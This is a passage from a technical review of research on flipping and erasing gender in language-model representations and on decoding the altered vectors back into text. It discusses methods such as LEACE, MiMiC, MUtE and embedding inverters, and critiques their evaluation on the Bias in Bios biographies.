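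For English verbs, Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find the concept direction in GPT-2 large and Llama 2. After "The kids", a successful flip makes "walks" more probable than "walk". Changing only this direction worked almost as often as the unaltered models chose the correct verb, even though the direction alone carried only 52% to 55% of the information about number, by their measure. The flip failed for the gender of French adjectives. The researchers attribute the failure to the French version of GPT-2, which is smaller and had less training data.

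Guerner and colleagues' causal model assumes that a language model first draws a value of the concept, partly at random, and that this value then helps determine the hidden state. Real language models have no such variable. In GPT-2, the preceding words completely determine the hidden state. Guerner and colleagues call this a minor departure from reality. They prove that their criteria for a good concept direction follow from the assumed model, but the proof doesn't show that GPT-2 works that way. The flip draws the concept part afresh from other contexts, which places it at the second level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. They use "counterfactual" to refer to states that wouldn't otherwise occur.

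### Erasure as half of a flip

Both methods first remove the concept part and then fill it in again. They need a rule for filling it in because the projection loses information. It sends both (3, 1) and (5, 1) to the same erased state, (0, 1), so knowing that the text describes a man isn't enough to recover the original state.

Saillenfest's MUtE avoids this loss. It starts from a theoretical limit in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025). If an erasure leaves no information about a concept A in a representation X, the most information about X it can preserve is H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains after learning A.

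Suppose a representation has eight equally likely values, four for men and four for women. It carries 3 bits of information, and gender accounts for 1 of them, so a perfect erasure can keep at most 2. The erasure reaches this limit by pairing each male value with one female value and mapping both to the same erased value. The four erased values are then equally likely for men and women, and anyone who knows the gender can recover the original value.

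The pairs also define a flip, because each value's counterpart is its partner. Saillenfest extends this to continuous vectors. Within each class i, the erasure must be a one-to-one map fᵢ onto a distribution that all classes share. Running one class's map forwards and another's backwards gives

counterpart of x in class j = fⱼ⁻¹(fᵢ(x))

Two representations are counterparts exactly when they have the same erased state. Conversely, any one-to-one map that turns the men's distribution into the women's can serve as an erasure if one applies it only to the men's representations. For Gaussian classes, MiMiC is such a map.

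### Turning each class into the same Gaussian

MUtE alternates rotations and rank adjustments, following a method by Laparra, Camps-Valls and Malo (2011). Each round applies the same rotation to every class, then uses each value's rank within its class to give every coordinate a standard Gaussian distribution.

The rotations matter because coordinates can each have a Gaussian distribution and still be correlated. For example, if two Gaussian coordinates have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, ranking them changes nothing. Rotating them by 45 degrees removes the correlation and gives them variances of 1.5 and 0.5, which the next ranking step can bring to 1. Less regular distributions need more rounds. Saillenfest chooses each rotation from the main axes of one class, taking the classes in turn, and stops when a probe does no better than always guessing the most common class. This took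 70 rounds for the biographies and 150 for tweets labeled by dialect.

### When the predicted class is wrong

MUtE fits the ranking steps using the true labels. Erasure has to work without those labels on new texts, so MUtE predicts each text's class from its representation and applies the steps for that class.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, class A had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B had mean 4 and standard deviation 2. A member of class A with value 3 is three standard deviations above its class mean, so its correct counterpart in class B is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. But if the classes are equally common, a value of 3 is about 40 times more likely to come from class B, so the predictor will label it B. MUtE then treats the point as a member of B and moves it in the wrong direction, to −0.5, the counterpart in A.

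Saillenfest saw the same thing in artificial two-dimensional data, where misclassified points moved roughly opposite to the intended direction. In one of his two datasets, a probe could identify the class only 81% of the time before erasure. If MUtE's predictor did about as well, almost one point in five followed the wrong steps. Yet after erasure, a probe did no better than chance. A point that follows the wrong steps can still end up in the middle of the shared distribution, where a probe can't identify its class, so successful erasure doesn't guarantee correct counterparts.

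Saillenfest also derives a formula for how much these errors slow the approach to a Gaussian, and describes this penalty as always positive. The formula averages, over the misrouted points, the logarithm of the ratio of a point's density in its true class to its density in the predicted class. In the example, this logarithm is always negative because the predictor picks the class with the higher density, so the formula can't be right in general. The derivation doesn't account for the fact that correctly routed and misrouted points can land in the same place. The broader conclusion still holds, because misrouted points can prevent the classes from matching exactly.

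### What MUtE erased and what it kept

The erasure itself worked well on real texts. A neural network probe's accuracy fell to 53.2% for gender in Bias in Bios and 50.2% for dialect in tweets, both close to the accuracy of always guessing the same class.

The next table shows how useful the representations remained for two other tasks, naming the profession in a biography and telling happy tweets from sad ones. The number after the slash is the combined gap between the two groups, calculated as in the tests of MiMiC. FaRM and KRaM train neural networks to remove a concept.

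| Representations | Biographies: accuracy / gap | Tweets: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.0% / 0.164 | 75.8% / 0.156 |
| FaRM | 55.4% / 0.082 | 73.3% / 0.079 |
| KRaM | 51.2% / 0.056 | 73.1% / 0.084 |
| MUtE | 70.2% / 0.091 | 71.0% / 0.094 |

MUtE kept far more information about professions than the other two methods but left a somewhat larger gap. For tweets, it did slightly worse than both on each measure. On GloVe word vectors, the correlation between similarity scores and human ratings was about the same after MUtE (0.71) as before (0.70), but fell to 0.53 with FaRM and 0.33 with KRaM. MUtE kept only 19% of each word's nearest neighbours, though FaRM kept 13% and KRaM 10%.

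The profession classifier loses almost 10 points even though the erasure is supposed to lose nothing but the class. The theory guarantees only that someone who knows a text's class can recover the original vector. The classifier isn't given the class, so it relies on men and women of the same profession having similar erased states.

Exact matching can make this impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the men and 25% of the women are nurses, and that a vector determines the profession. A map that turns the men's distribution into the women's must make 25% of the men nurses. At least one man in five therefore gets a counterpart with a different profession but the same erased state.

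In an edited biography, by contrast, "he" becomes "she" and the profession stays the same. MUtE's counterparts could be used to answer a causal question only if gender caused the whole difference between the two classes, including who becomes a nurse and who gets a biography on the web. Lemberger and Saillenfest's method is less prone to this problem because it keeps each text's x⊥, whatever its class.

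### Whether the map identifies a counterfactual

Even if gender were responsible for every difference, the conditions on erasure would not determine each individual's counterpart. In the example with eight values, there are 24 ways to pair the men with the women, and all of them erase gender perfectly and keep 2 bits.

The continuous case has infinitely many solutions because, as with MiMiC, one could rotate the women's Gaussian cloud by any angle before running their steps backwards. A half turn gives the reversed map from the one-dimensional example.

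Saillenfest's preference for straight shifts narrows the choice. The first ranking step moves each class's median to the origin, so if the later steps change little, each flip roughly follows the line between the class averages. This rules out the half turn, as does the accuracy on professions, which also ruled it out for MiMiC.

But it doesn't leave exactly one map. In the earlier example, class A has two independent coordinates and class B has a correlation of 0.5. With the single 45-degree rotation, MUtE sends (1, 0) to about (0.97, 0.26), the same point as optimal transport. If it rotated by 22.5 degrees in the first round and by a further 45 in the second, it would send (1, 0) to about (0.96, 0.22). Both sequences match the classes exactly. The difference is small here, but the counterfactual depends on the order of the rotations, which Saillenfest chose for speed.

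MUtE therefore assumes its counterfactual rather than identifying it from the data. This assumption also conflicts with Lemberger and Saillenfest's 2024 argument, because MUtE gives every representation exactly one counterpart in each other class, a kind of fixed geometric link they had rejected. In the causal model, MUtE keeps the same noise term when the class changes, while the earlier method draws a new one. Evidence that gender shifts representations in a roughly constant direction makes keeping the noise term more plausible for gender, but that evidence concerns the average change and doesn't show how individual texts differ from it.

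One could test the assumption directly by measuring how far each flipped vector lies from the vector of the corresponding edited text. Saillenfest compares the two only after decoding the flipped vectors into words, so his scores also reflect the inverter's errors.

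## Turning an altered representation back into text

Nobody can look at a vector of 768 numbers and see whether it still describes the same lawyer. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, the published version of *Intervention Lens*, therefore turn altered vectors into text that people can read. Their method has three steps:

1. Encode a biography s as a single vector, enc(s).
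2. Alter the vector with a function f, which can be LEACE, MiMiC or MiMiC+.
3. Run an inverter, enc⁻¹, on the altered vector to get a new text, s′.

In one line, s′ = enc⁻¹(f(enc(s))).

In one example, a woman has an undergraduate degree from Emory University and a law degree from the University of Houston. The decoded text describes a man with an undergraduate degree from "Houston College of Law" and a law degree from Emory. The flip was meant to change the pronouns, not swap the universities. Either the second or the third step could have caused the swap, so the decoded text is hard to interpret without knowing how the inverter works and how often it makes mistakes.

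### How the inverter works

The inverter follows a design from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, a privacy study by Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023). Companies often send vectors instead of texts to outside databases, and Morris and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who had the vectors could recover the texts. Given a vector e, the task is to find the text x that maximizes cos(enc(x), e), the cosine similarity between the text's vector and e. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

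Trying every text is impossible. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴³ texts of 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues instead train two networks of about 235 million parameters each, both starting from T5-base, a model that takes one text and writes another. The first network proposes a text, and the second, the corrector, revises it:

1. The first network receives e and writes a guess. It learned to do this from 5 million Wikipedia passages and their vectors. Because T5 expects a sequence of word vectors, a small additional network expands e into 16 vectors that take the place of words.
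2. The encoder computes the vector of the guess.
3. The corrector receives e, the vector of the guess, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It then writes a new text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new text until the vectors are close enough or the allotted number of rounds runs out.

Morris and colleagues trained the corrector on single corrections, each from a first guess to the true text, but found that it also works when applied repeatedly. They can also keep several candidates at each round. With eight candidates, for example, the corrector generates eight revisions of each, and the program keeps the eight of these 64 texts whose vectors are closest to e. The procedure requires running the encoder but not access to its weights.

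One of their examples is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen:

| Text | Birth date | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| After one correction | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| After two corrections | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
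| After three corrections | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The last correction only restores a comma. After the first correction, the text's similarity to the target vector is already 0.99, although the birthday and the town are still wrong. A text can therefore be very close to the target and still contain false details.

### How accurate it is on ordinary vectors

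Morris and colleagues tested the inverter on 32-token Wikipedia passages encoded with GTR-base, which Avitan and colleagues also use. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Procedure | BLEU | Exact matches | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 31.9 | 0% | 0.91 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% | 0.96 |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% | 0.99 |
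| 50 corrections, several candidates | 97.3 | 92.0% | 0.99 |

Most of the inverter's accuracy comes from re-encoding each guess. In a separate test, it recovered 52.0% of the passages exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that never computed the vector of its own guess recovered 4.2%. The first guess hardly matters, since the corrector recovered 50.0% of the passages in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the first network's guess. The final text therefore depends mostly on the vector, at least when the vector comes from a real text.

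Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiment with the original inverter in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. They got a BLEU of 98.5 and recovered 94% of the texts exactly. They found that accuracy depends on the length of the text. An inverter for one of OpenAI's encoders, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, reached a BLEU of 54.3 on texts averaging 81 tokens but only 43.4 on texts of about 32 tokens, although shorter texts should be easier. Unfamiliar subject matter also causes errors. On 32-token clinical notes, Morris and colleagues' Wikipedia inverter had a BLEU of 55.6 and changed the name "Arntson" to "Arpson".

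Small changes to the vector can do even more harm. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate, a search engine that used the vectors worked almost as well as before, but the inverter's BLEU fell to 13% of its previous value. Seputis and colleagues lowered BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection of texts by storing the coordinates less precisely. The exact wording of a text seems to depend on fine differences between vectors, while its general topic survives larger changes. A flip also moves the vector, so it can change the details of a biography even if it preserves the broad meaning.

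*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends the inverter to newer commercial encoders, so the design is not limited to GTR-base. But each encoder needs its own trained inverter.

### Decoding the lawyer's biography

The median biography in Bias in Bios has 72 tokens, so Avitan and colleagues trained their inverter on 64-token sequences, first from Wikipedia and then from the biographies. Because of this limit, many of the decoded texts break off mid-sentence.

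Barry Wax's biography says that he was selected to Super Lawyers for 2017–2018 and is admitted to practice before the courts in Florida. After MiMiC, the decoded text is about "Ms. Wax", whom her peers selected in 2016. It adds that she works on labor and employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law, none of which the original mentions, and it omits the sentence about the Florida courts. The method therefore produces a different short biography of a Florida lawyer, with a woman as its subject, rather than a copy of the original with only the gender changed.

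LEACE should have removed the lawyer's gender, but the text decoded afterward still refers to "Barry Wax" and "his practice". The year has changed here too, to 2018.

### Fluency

To test whether the flips damage the language of the texts, Avitan and colleagues measured the texts' perplexity under two language models (lower means more predictable). They also decoded the unaltered vectors to separate the effect of altering a vector from the effect of the inverter.

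| Text | Perplexity, Mistral-7B | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biography | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Decoded without alteration | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| Decoded after LEACE | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| Decoded after MiMiC | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| Decoded after MiMiC+ | 19.14 | 48.84 |

Altering the vectors hardly affected perplexity. Decoding them into text had a much larger effect, halving perplexity as measured by GPT-2. Avitan and colleagues suggest that the inverter simplifies the texts.

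Fluent output is weak evidence that the flips themselves work well. The inverter is a language model that learned to write biographies, so it will probably write predictable sentences even when it receives a poor vector. The text about "Ms. Wax" practicing family law is as fluent as the original but has a different meaning. The 2025 version of the paper adds that perplexity can miss shifts in meaning or style, and recommends using it with human judgments.

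### Which gender readers saw

Five native English speakers, recruited online, read original and decoded texts and decided whether the subject of each was male, female or unclear. The table gives the results in percent, with original texts before the arrow and decoded texts after it. There were 100 judgments for each entry.

| Original gender and method | Read as male | Read as female | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
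| Female, MiMiC | 3 → 82 | 97 → 17 | 0 → 1 |
| Male, MiMiC | 90 → 9 | 10 → 86 | 0 → 5 |
| Female, MiMiC+ | 12 → 84 | 87 → 16 | 1 → 0 |
| Male, MiMiC+ | 91 → 9 | 9 → 88 | 0 → 3 |
| Female, LEACE | 11 → 66 | 85 → 26 | 4 → 8 |
| Male, LEACE | 92 → 64 | 5 → 32 | 3 → 4 |

MiMiC changed the gender that readers saw in most texts, in both directions. Some of the remaining errors may be the readers' own, since they disagreed with the dataset's label for 3% to 15% of the original texts. MiMiC+ moved the vectors much further than MiMiC but did only about 2 points better.

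Avitan and colleagues publish a random sample of decoded texts that shows the failures. In one, MiMiC should have turned a nurse called Naomi into a man, but the decoded text still uses "Naomi" and "she", and it omits her earlier job at Duke University's hospital.

The LEACE results look at first as if erasure had turned women into men. But after LEACE, readers saw a man in 66% of the texts that had been about women and in 64% of those that had been about men. They saw a woman in 26% and 32%. Differences this small could easily be chance, so readers could hardly tell the two groups apart any longer, which is what an erasure should achieve. (With 100 judgments per group, a weak trace of the original gender could go unnoticed.)

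When the vector no longer specifies a gender, the inverter has to supply one, because a biography in English can hardly avoid "he" or "she". It made the subject male about two times out of three. The biographies alone don't explain this skew, because only 52% of those short enough for the inverter are about men. The Wikipedia passages used earlier to train the inverter may have contributed, but Avitan and colleagues did not test this.

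Some of the texts generated after erasure are inconsistent. One begins "She focuses her practice" and then refers to the same lawyer as "Mr. Robinson". Erasure removed the lawyer's gender from the representation, but the text has to specify one, and the inverter filled in different genders in different sentences.

### Whether the flips made the texts worse

The same readers also compared each decoded text with its original and chose the more readable one, or said the two were about equal.

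| Original gender and method | Original better | Decoded better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, MiMiC | 71 | 21 | 8 |
| Male, MiMiC | 41 | 44 | 15 |
| Female, MiMiC+ | 76 | 14 | 10 |
| Male, MiMiC+ | 41 | 46 | 13 |
| Female, LEACE | 55 | 16 | 29 |
| Male, LEACE | 52 | 28 | 20 |

Avitan and colleagues conclude that readability fell when MiMiC or MiMiC+ changed women's biographies into men's, but not in the other four cases. This conclusion is too favorable because they tested whether readers preferred the original in more than half of all comparisons, and counted every "same" against the original. For women's biographies after LEACE, readers preferred the original in 55 of 100 comparisons and the altered version in 16, but 55 out of 100 is not significantly more than half. Without the ties, readers preferred the original in 55 of 71 comparisons, which would happen by chance less than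 once in a thousand times. For men's biographies after LEACE, they preferred it in 52 of 80, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.005.

The grammar results have the same problem. Avitan and colleagues found no significant loss in any of the six cases, but many judgments were ties. When readers had a preference, they chose the original more often in all six cases, including by 37 to 6 when MiMiC changed the gender from female to male. Agreement between readers was low, with kappa scores of 0.23 for readability and 0.21 for grammar, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

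It is unclear why the women's biographies fared worse. The readers never judged texts decoded from unaltered vectors, so the loss could come from the flip or from the inverter. Women's biographies also lost more than men's after LEACE, which isn't meant to turn them into men's biographies. Perhaps the inverter reconstructs women's biographies less well even from unaltered vectors.

### Comparing flips by their decoded texts

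Saillenfest used the same kind of inverter to compare MUtE with two linear flips, the mean shift and MiMiC's affine map. He took 628 short biographies from Bias in Bios, none longer than the texts in the inverter's training data, and encoded them with GTR-base. He then flipped gender in the embeddings, using the true labels, and decoded the results. He also had a copy of each biography in which a rule-based program had swapped the gendered words.

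The substitution rate in the table is the share of gendered words, such as "he", "her" and "Mrs", in the decoded texts that have the intended gender. BLEU measures how closely each decoded text matches the altered copy. The first row gives the scores when the inverter decodes the vectors of the altered copies, so it indicates how well a perfect flip could score.

| Vector decoded | Substitution rate | BLEU |
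|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | 0.98 | 78.7 |
| Mean shift | 0.46 | 61.0 |
| MiMiC's affine map | 0.65 | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 0.85 | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 0.92 | 31.2 |

MUtE changed more of the gendered words but preserved much less of the rest of the text. Saillenfest sees MUtE's low BLEU score as a sign of a thorough intervention. He argues that the linear flips score high largely because they barely change the vector, so the inverter more or less reproduces the original text.

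He is right that the linear flips often fail to change the gender. After the mean shift, fewer than half of the gendered words were correct. But the rest of his explanation conflicts with the first row of the table, where the vectors of the altered copies gave a substitution rate of 0.98 with a BLEU of 78.7. The gender can therefore change almost completely without a low overlap.

BLEU scores also depend on the reference text. Saillenfest describes BLEU here as overlap with the source text, but he computed it against the altered copies, in which the pronouns are already swapped. A flip that leaves "he" where the copy has "she" therefore lowers the score. The linear flips scored well despite the pronouns they missed because they kept the words that were supposed to stay.

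His published examples show the same trade-off. One biography is about a man with a degree in mathematics education from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. After the linear flip, the decoded text begins "He received her BA" but has both universities right. After MUtE, all the pronouns are female, but Mercyhurst College has moved to South Carolina and the doctorate is from an "Eric University" in Pennsylvania. (The original misspells the town of Erie.)

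The altered copy may be the wrong standard for MUtE, which is designed to produce a vector typical of women's biographies. These may differ from men's in more than their pronouns, so some of the words that BLEU counts as errors could be differences that MUtE was supposed to introduce. This could explain a change of profession or tone, but it is unlikely to explain a change in the state where a college is located.

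Saillenfest also credits MUtE's success to its close match with the other class's distribution, but the last row casts doubt on this. The linear map he fitted to imitate MUtE changed more of the gendered words than MUtE did, with nearly the same BLEU. So MUtE's advantage over MiMiC's affine map doesn't seem to depend on a curved map. It may come from a stronger push or a different direction. To find out, one could strengthen the other linear flips until they also reached a substitution rate of 0.85 and then compare BLEU scores, but Saillenfest reports only one strength for each.

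The rate of 0.65 for MiMiC's affine map does not necessarily conflict with the 82% and 86% in Avitan and colleagues' test, because the two studies measure different things. The substitution rate counts every gendered word, while a reader gives one answer for a whole text and may judge that it is about a woman even if it contains one stray "he". The studies also used different texts and may have used differently trained inverters.

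### What the inverter can add or hide

When the inverter was given the vectors of real altered copies, BLEU was only 78.7, so the inverter alone caused a substantial loss. MUtE's score was another 46 points lower. Part of that gap must come from the flip, because the flipped vectors differ from those of the real altered copies. Part may also be further inverter error, because the inverter was not trained on flipped vectors.

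The same limitation affects Avitan and colleagues' comparison with texts decoded from unaltered vectors. These texts show how many mistakes the inverter makes when nothing has been flipped. If it makes more mistakes on altered vectors, subtracting this baseline error will still leave some of the inverter's changes attributed to the flip. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely separate the inverter's changes from the flip's, and note that the inverter often changes numbers and places or paraphrases the text.

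The decoded text can differ extensively from the original. In an example from the instructions to the readers, the original describes a woman who studied at the Wimbledon School of Art and later with Cecil Collins and Sybil Andrews. The decoded text describes a man who studied at the London College of Art with "Andrew Davies and Sybil Kennedy". It is still about a painter who lived in several countries, but it gives almost no reliable information about what would have been different for this person.

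Added details can mislead in a more systematic way. Morris and colleagues found that their inverter generally recovered common words better than rare ones. When the vector doesn't determine a detail, an inverter trained on biographies is likely to write something common in biographies. After a flip to "female", this may be something common in biographies of women. A reader could then mistake a pattern the inverter learned for an association in the encoder.

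Encoding the decoded text again and measuring its cosine similarity to the altered vector would help to locate such errors. If the similarity is low, the inverter has failed to find a text that fits the vector, or no such text exists. If it is high, the flip is a more likely source of any odd content. The corrector already needs the vector of each guess, so the check adds almost no computation. Neither Avitan and colleagues nor Saillenfest report this check, though they evaluate the decoded texts in other ways. It would not catch every error, since the sentence about Nabo Gass reached a similarity of 0.99 with the wrong birthday.

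### Exact inversion of hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) presents SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from hidden states without training an inverter. It uses the states that one layer computes for all the words of the prompt, instead of a single vector for the whole text. SipIt is designed for models that process text from left to right, so each state depends only on its own word and the words before it. The algorithm can therefore work through the prompt in order, looking for the word that produces the next state exactly, given the words already found.

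In a test on GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered every token of every 20-token prompt from hidden states. Exact recovery is possible in principle because such models are almost always injective, meaning that different prompts produce different hidden states. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies a gradient-based method for the same task and notes that injectivity leaves only one correct answer, so the hard part is finding it efficiently.

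This precision is of little use for producing counterfactuals. SipIt recovers the original text from unaltered states, but the researcher already has that text. It could produce a new text from altered states only if some text had exactly those states.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that there is almost never a text that would produce the altered representation. A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context length can receive only a finite number of prompts, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points could reach another only by coincidence. The authors show that the probability of this is zero, even if the vector is the difference between two class averages, as in the mean shift. If someone chose the vector so that one altered state matched the state from another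 prompt, the match would almost surely fail at the next word.

They also used SipIt to search for matching prompts in three open-weight models and found none. When they replaced each altered state with the nearest token, the resulting prompt did not reproduce the altered states or the model's altered responses.

The proof covers states computed word by word in models that generate text, and assumes that the researcher adds the same vector at every word, so it doesn't apply directly to MiMiC or to the averaged vectors of GTR-base. But the number of 64-token texts is also finite, so a flipped biography vector probably matches no text exactly. Decoding can still be useful, because a text whose vector is very close to the flipped one may be a good approximation. How close the nearest text usually is has to be measured, and the similarity check described above would give part of the answer.

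SipIt can fail visibly on an altered state, because it finds no word that fits. A trained inverter always produces output, usually fluent, which can hide the fact that no text corresponds to the state.

Other methods use a language model to describe a hidden state in words. Avitan and colleagues mention one of them, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), as related work. A description such as "a female lawyer in Florida" could help check a flip, but it would not be a candidate for the biography itself. A string counterfactual has to give back the flipped vector when it is encoded. A good description doesn't have to do this, and the words "a female lawyer in Florida" would not.

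## What the decoded texts show, and training classifiers on counterfactuals

An odd detail in one decoded biography may come from the inverter. Across thousands of biographies, researchers can discount much of what the inverter does, because it also changes texts whose vectors nobody has flipped. Avitan and colleagues did this by counting words. They took the biographies of up to 64 tokens from one part of Bias in Bios, 7,578 about men and 6,982 about women, and compared the texts decoded after an intervention with those decoded without one. Each word w gets a score:

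score(w) = log (share of w after the intervention / share of w without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "developer" appears 10 times per 100,000 words in the women's original biographies, 14 times after plain decoding and 28 times after a flip to "male". The inverter alone caused the rise from 10 to 14, so the score measures only the doubling from 14 to 28, which gives log 2, or about 0.69. It is called a log-odds ratio because, if the two sets of decoded texts are equally long, the odds are 2 to 1 that a randomly chosen "developer" comes from a flipped text.

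The score can't correct for errors that the inverter makes only on flipped vectors. It also doesn't account for how common a word is, so a rise from 5 occurrences to 25 scores the same as a rise from 5,000 to 25,000. Avitan and colleagues leave out words with a frequency below 5, but their lists give no counts and still contain strings such as "kau" and "1215242727". A group of related words is therefore better evidence than any single word.

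### Changes beyond pronouns

The table shows a selection from the words that changed most.

| Intervention | More frequent | Less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, male to female | ms, jennifer, newborn, maternal, domestic | himself, prof, enterprise, hardware |
| MiMiC, female to male | mr, robert, developer, managers, llp | mrs, nicole, caring, classrooms |
| MiMiC+, male to female | ms, nurses, maternity, parenting | he, engineer, developer |
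| MiMiC+, female to male | mr, developer, chairman, hardware | she, pregnancy, elementary, assisting |
| LEACE, originally female | mr, him, authority, adventure | compassion, babies, volunteering |
| LEACE, originally male | ms, grace, leaders, teach | elite, theater, mentor |

Pronouns, titles and first names changed as intended, but so did words about family and work, such as "LLP", which is part of many law firms' names. LEACE made women's and men's biographies more like each other, as expected from a method that gives both classes the same average.

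Avitan and colleagues also sort the words into themes, but this interpretation is less rigorous. They treat "authority" as masculine but "leaders" as feminine, and they chose the themes after seeing which words had changed. A better check would be to have people sort the words without knowing which list each came from.

The researchers report that flipped biographies of male doctors often replace "Dr." with "Ms." They don't say how often, and "dr" is not among the 30 words that declined most. In one text from their published sample, "Dr. Russ Meka" becomes "Ms. Meka" but keeps a doctorate in global affairs. In another, a practitioner in Fayetteville, Arkansas, changes from an MD to an RN (registered nurse). A third doctor keeps the title "Dr." but now has a certificate from an academy of nurse practitioners. In all three cases, the text decoded without a flip has the original title or credentials,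 so decoding alone didn't cause the change.

The first two examples come from MiMiC+, which Avitan and colleagues say overuses stereotypes. MiMiC+ also turns Barry Wax, the Florida lawyer, into a woman who practices "all areas of family law", including child custody.

### Part of gender, or only correlated with it

These changes may mean that the encoder represents nursing, child care and family law as part of what makes a text about a woman. Another possibility is that biographies of women in this dataset mention these things more often, and the flip reproduced that correlation when it should have left the person's job unchanged.

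Which changes count as mistakes depends on the question. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019), which introduced the dataset, distinguishes between what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words and what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender. To test the effect of the words, the researchers removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles, which changed the predicted profession for 4.6% to 12.2% of the biographies, depending on the classifier. According to the paper, answering the question about the person would also require changing everything else correlated with gender.

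Turning an MD into an RN is an error if only the gendered words should change, but it might be right for some doctors if the person's gender should change, because gender can affect which career someone enters.

The biographies differ in more than their pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and eleven gendered words, then drew equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 professions. Classifiers still identified the subject's gender 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The most informative remaining words included "women", "husband" and "mother". The researchers suggest that men and women may present themselves differently or specialize in different areas of the same profession. So a shift towards family law could reflect a real difference between the male and female lawyers in the data.

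This supports Avitan and colleagues' claim that the vectors carry cues to gender beyond pronouns, but it doesn't show that the encoder represents those cues as part of gender. Avitan and colleagues attribute the changes to "biases in the dataset" in one place and to associations in language models in another.

We can't use the word lists to decide between them, as a hypothetical encoder shows. One coordinate records gendered words, and a separate coordinate is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. If 25% of the women and 5% of the men are nurses, as in the earlier example, the mean shift adds 0.20 to the nursing coordinate of every man's vector. The inverter may then write "RN", although the encoder keeps gender and nursing completely separate. MiMiC also matches the class averages, so it can have the same effect.

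Researchers could test for this by fitting the map to equal numbers of men and women from each profession. If doctors still became nurses, the gender imbalance between professions couldn't be the reason. A stricter test would fit the map to biographies paired with copies that differ only in their gendered words. Any remaining shift towards nursing would have to come from the encoder, the inverter or the fit of the map. Until someone runs such tests, the lists are better evidence about correlations in the biographies than about the encoder's concept of gender.

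### What a dataset with known causes could settle

Avitan and colleagues recommend testing their method on synthetic data in which the true causes are known. *LIBERTy* shows how to build such data by defining a structural causal model for generating texts. This causal model also produces each text's counterfactual, so nobody has to pay human editors to write one.

Two synthetic datasets of biographies can contain the same texts in the same proportions but have different counterfactuals. In one, gender affects only the pronouns, and women are more often nurses because of how the texts were collected. In the other, gender also influences which profession a person enters. A male doctor's counterfactual is always a female doctor in the first dataset, but sometimes a female nurse in the second.

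MiMiC and MUtE use only the texts' vectors and gender labels, so they would produce the same flips for both datasets. If the true counterfactuals differ between the datasets, these flips can't be right for both. Synthetic data with a known causal model could show how often a flip changes something it shouldn't, but not which causal model fits real biographies.

EEEC+, the collection of template texts about people's moods, is a small example, because in one version mood correlates with gender without either causing the other. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* reports that flipped and edited vectors received the same mood label less often with this correlation than without it. But a gender classifier gave both vectors the same label 95.0% of the time with the correlation and 93.9% without it. A flipped vector can therefore match the edited text on gender and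 still be a poor substitute for it.

### Training on decoded biographies

Researchers also use counterfactuals as training data to make classifiers depend less on gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues show why this matters with a classifier that predicted people's occupations using only which words their biographies contained. It recognized 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it recognized, so a recruiter who relied on it would see women underrepresented even further.

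The remedy is to add a flipped version of each biography, with the same profession label, to the training data. If the flips work, every profession has as many women as men, so gender no longer helps predict the profession.

Avitan and colleagues tried this with classifiers built on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The table uses the same measure as the MiMiC tests, the combined gap in true positive rates, but in percentage points. F1 combines precision and recall.

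| Training data | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42 | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Decoded without a flip | 81.52 | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Gendered words deleted | 85.33 | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals and LEACE texts | 86.59 | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals and MiMiC texts | 86.12 | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals and MiMiC+ texts | 85.76 | 80.31 | 10.59 |

All three kinds of decoded text reduced the gap. Avitan and colleagues say adding them worked better than deleting gendered words, but only MiMiC+ produced a smaller gap than deletion. With MiMiC+, accuracy was 0.7 points lower than with the original biographies and 0.4 points higher than with deletion.

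Even MiMiC+'s lead of 0.63 percentage points over deletion is uncertain, because the unit of the reported spread is unclear. Each result is an average over three training runs, and the spread for MiMiC+ is given as 0.01. If that means 0.01 percentage points, the runs were almost identical. If it is a fraction, the spread is one percentage point, which is larger than the lead.

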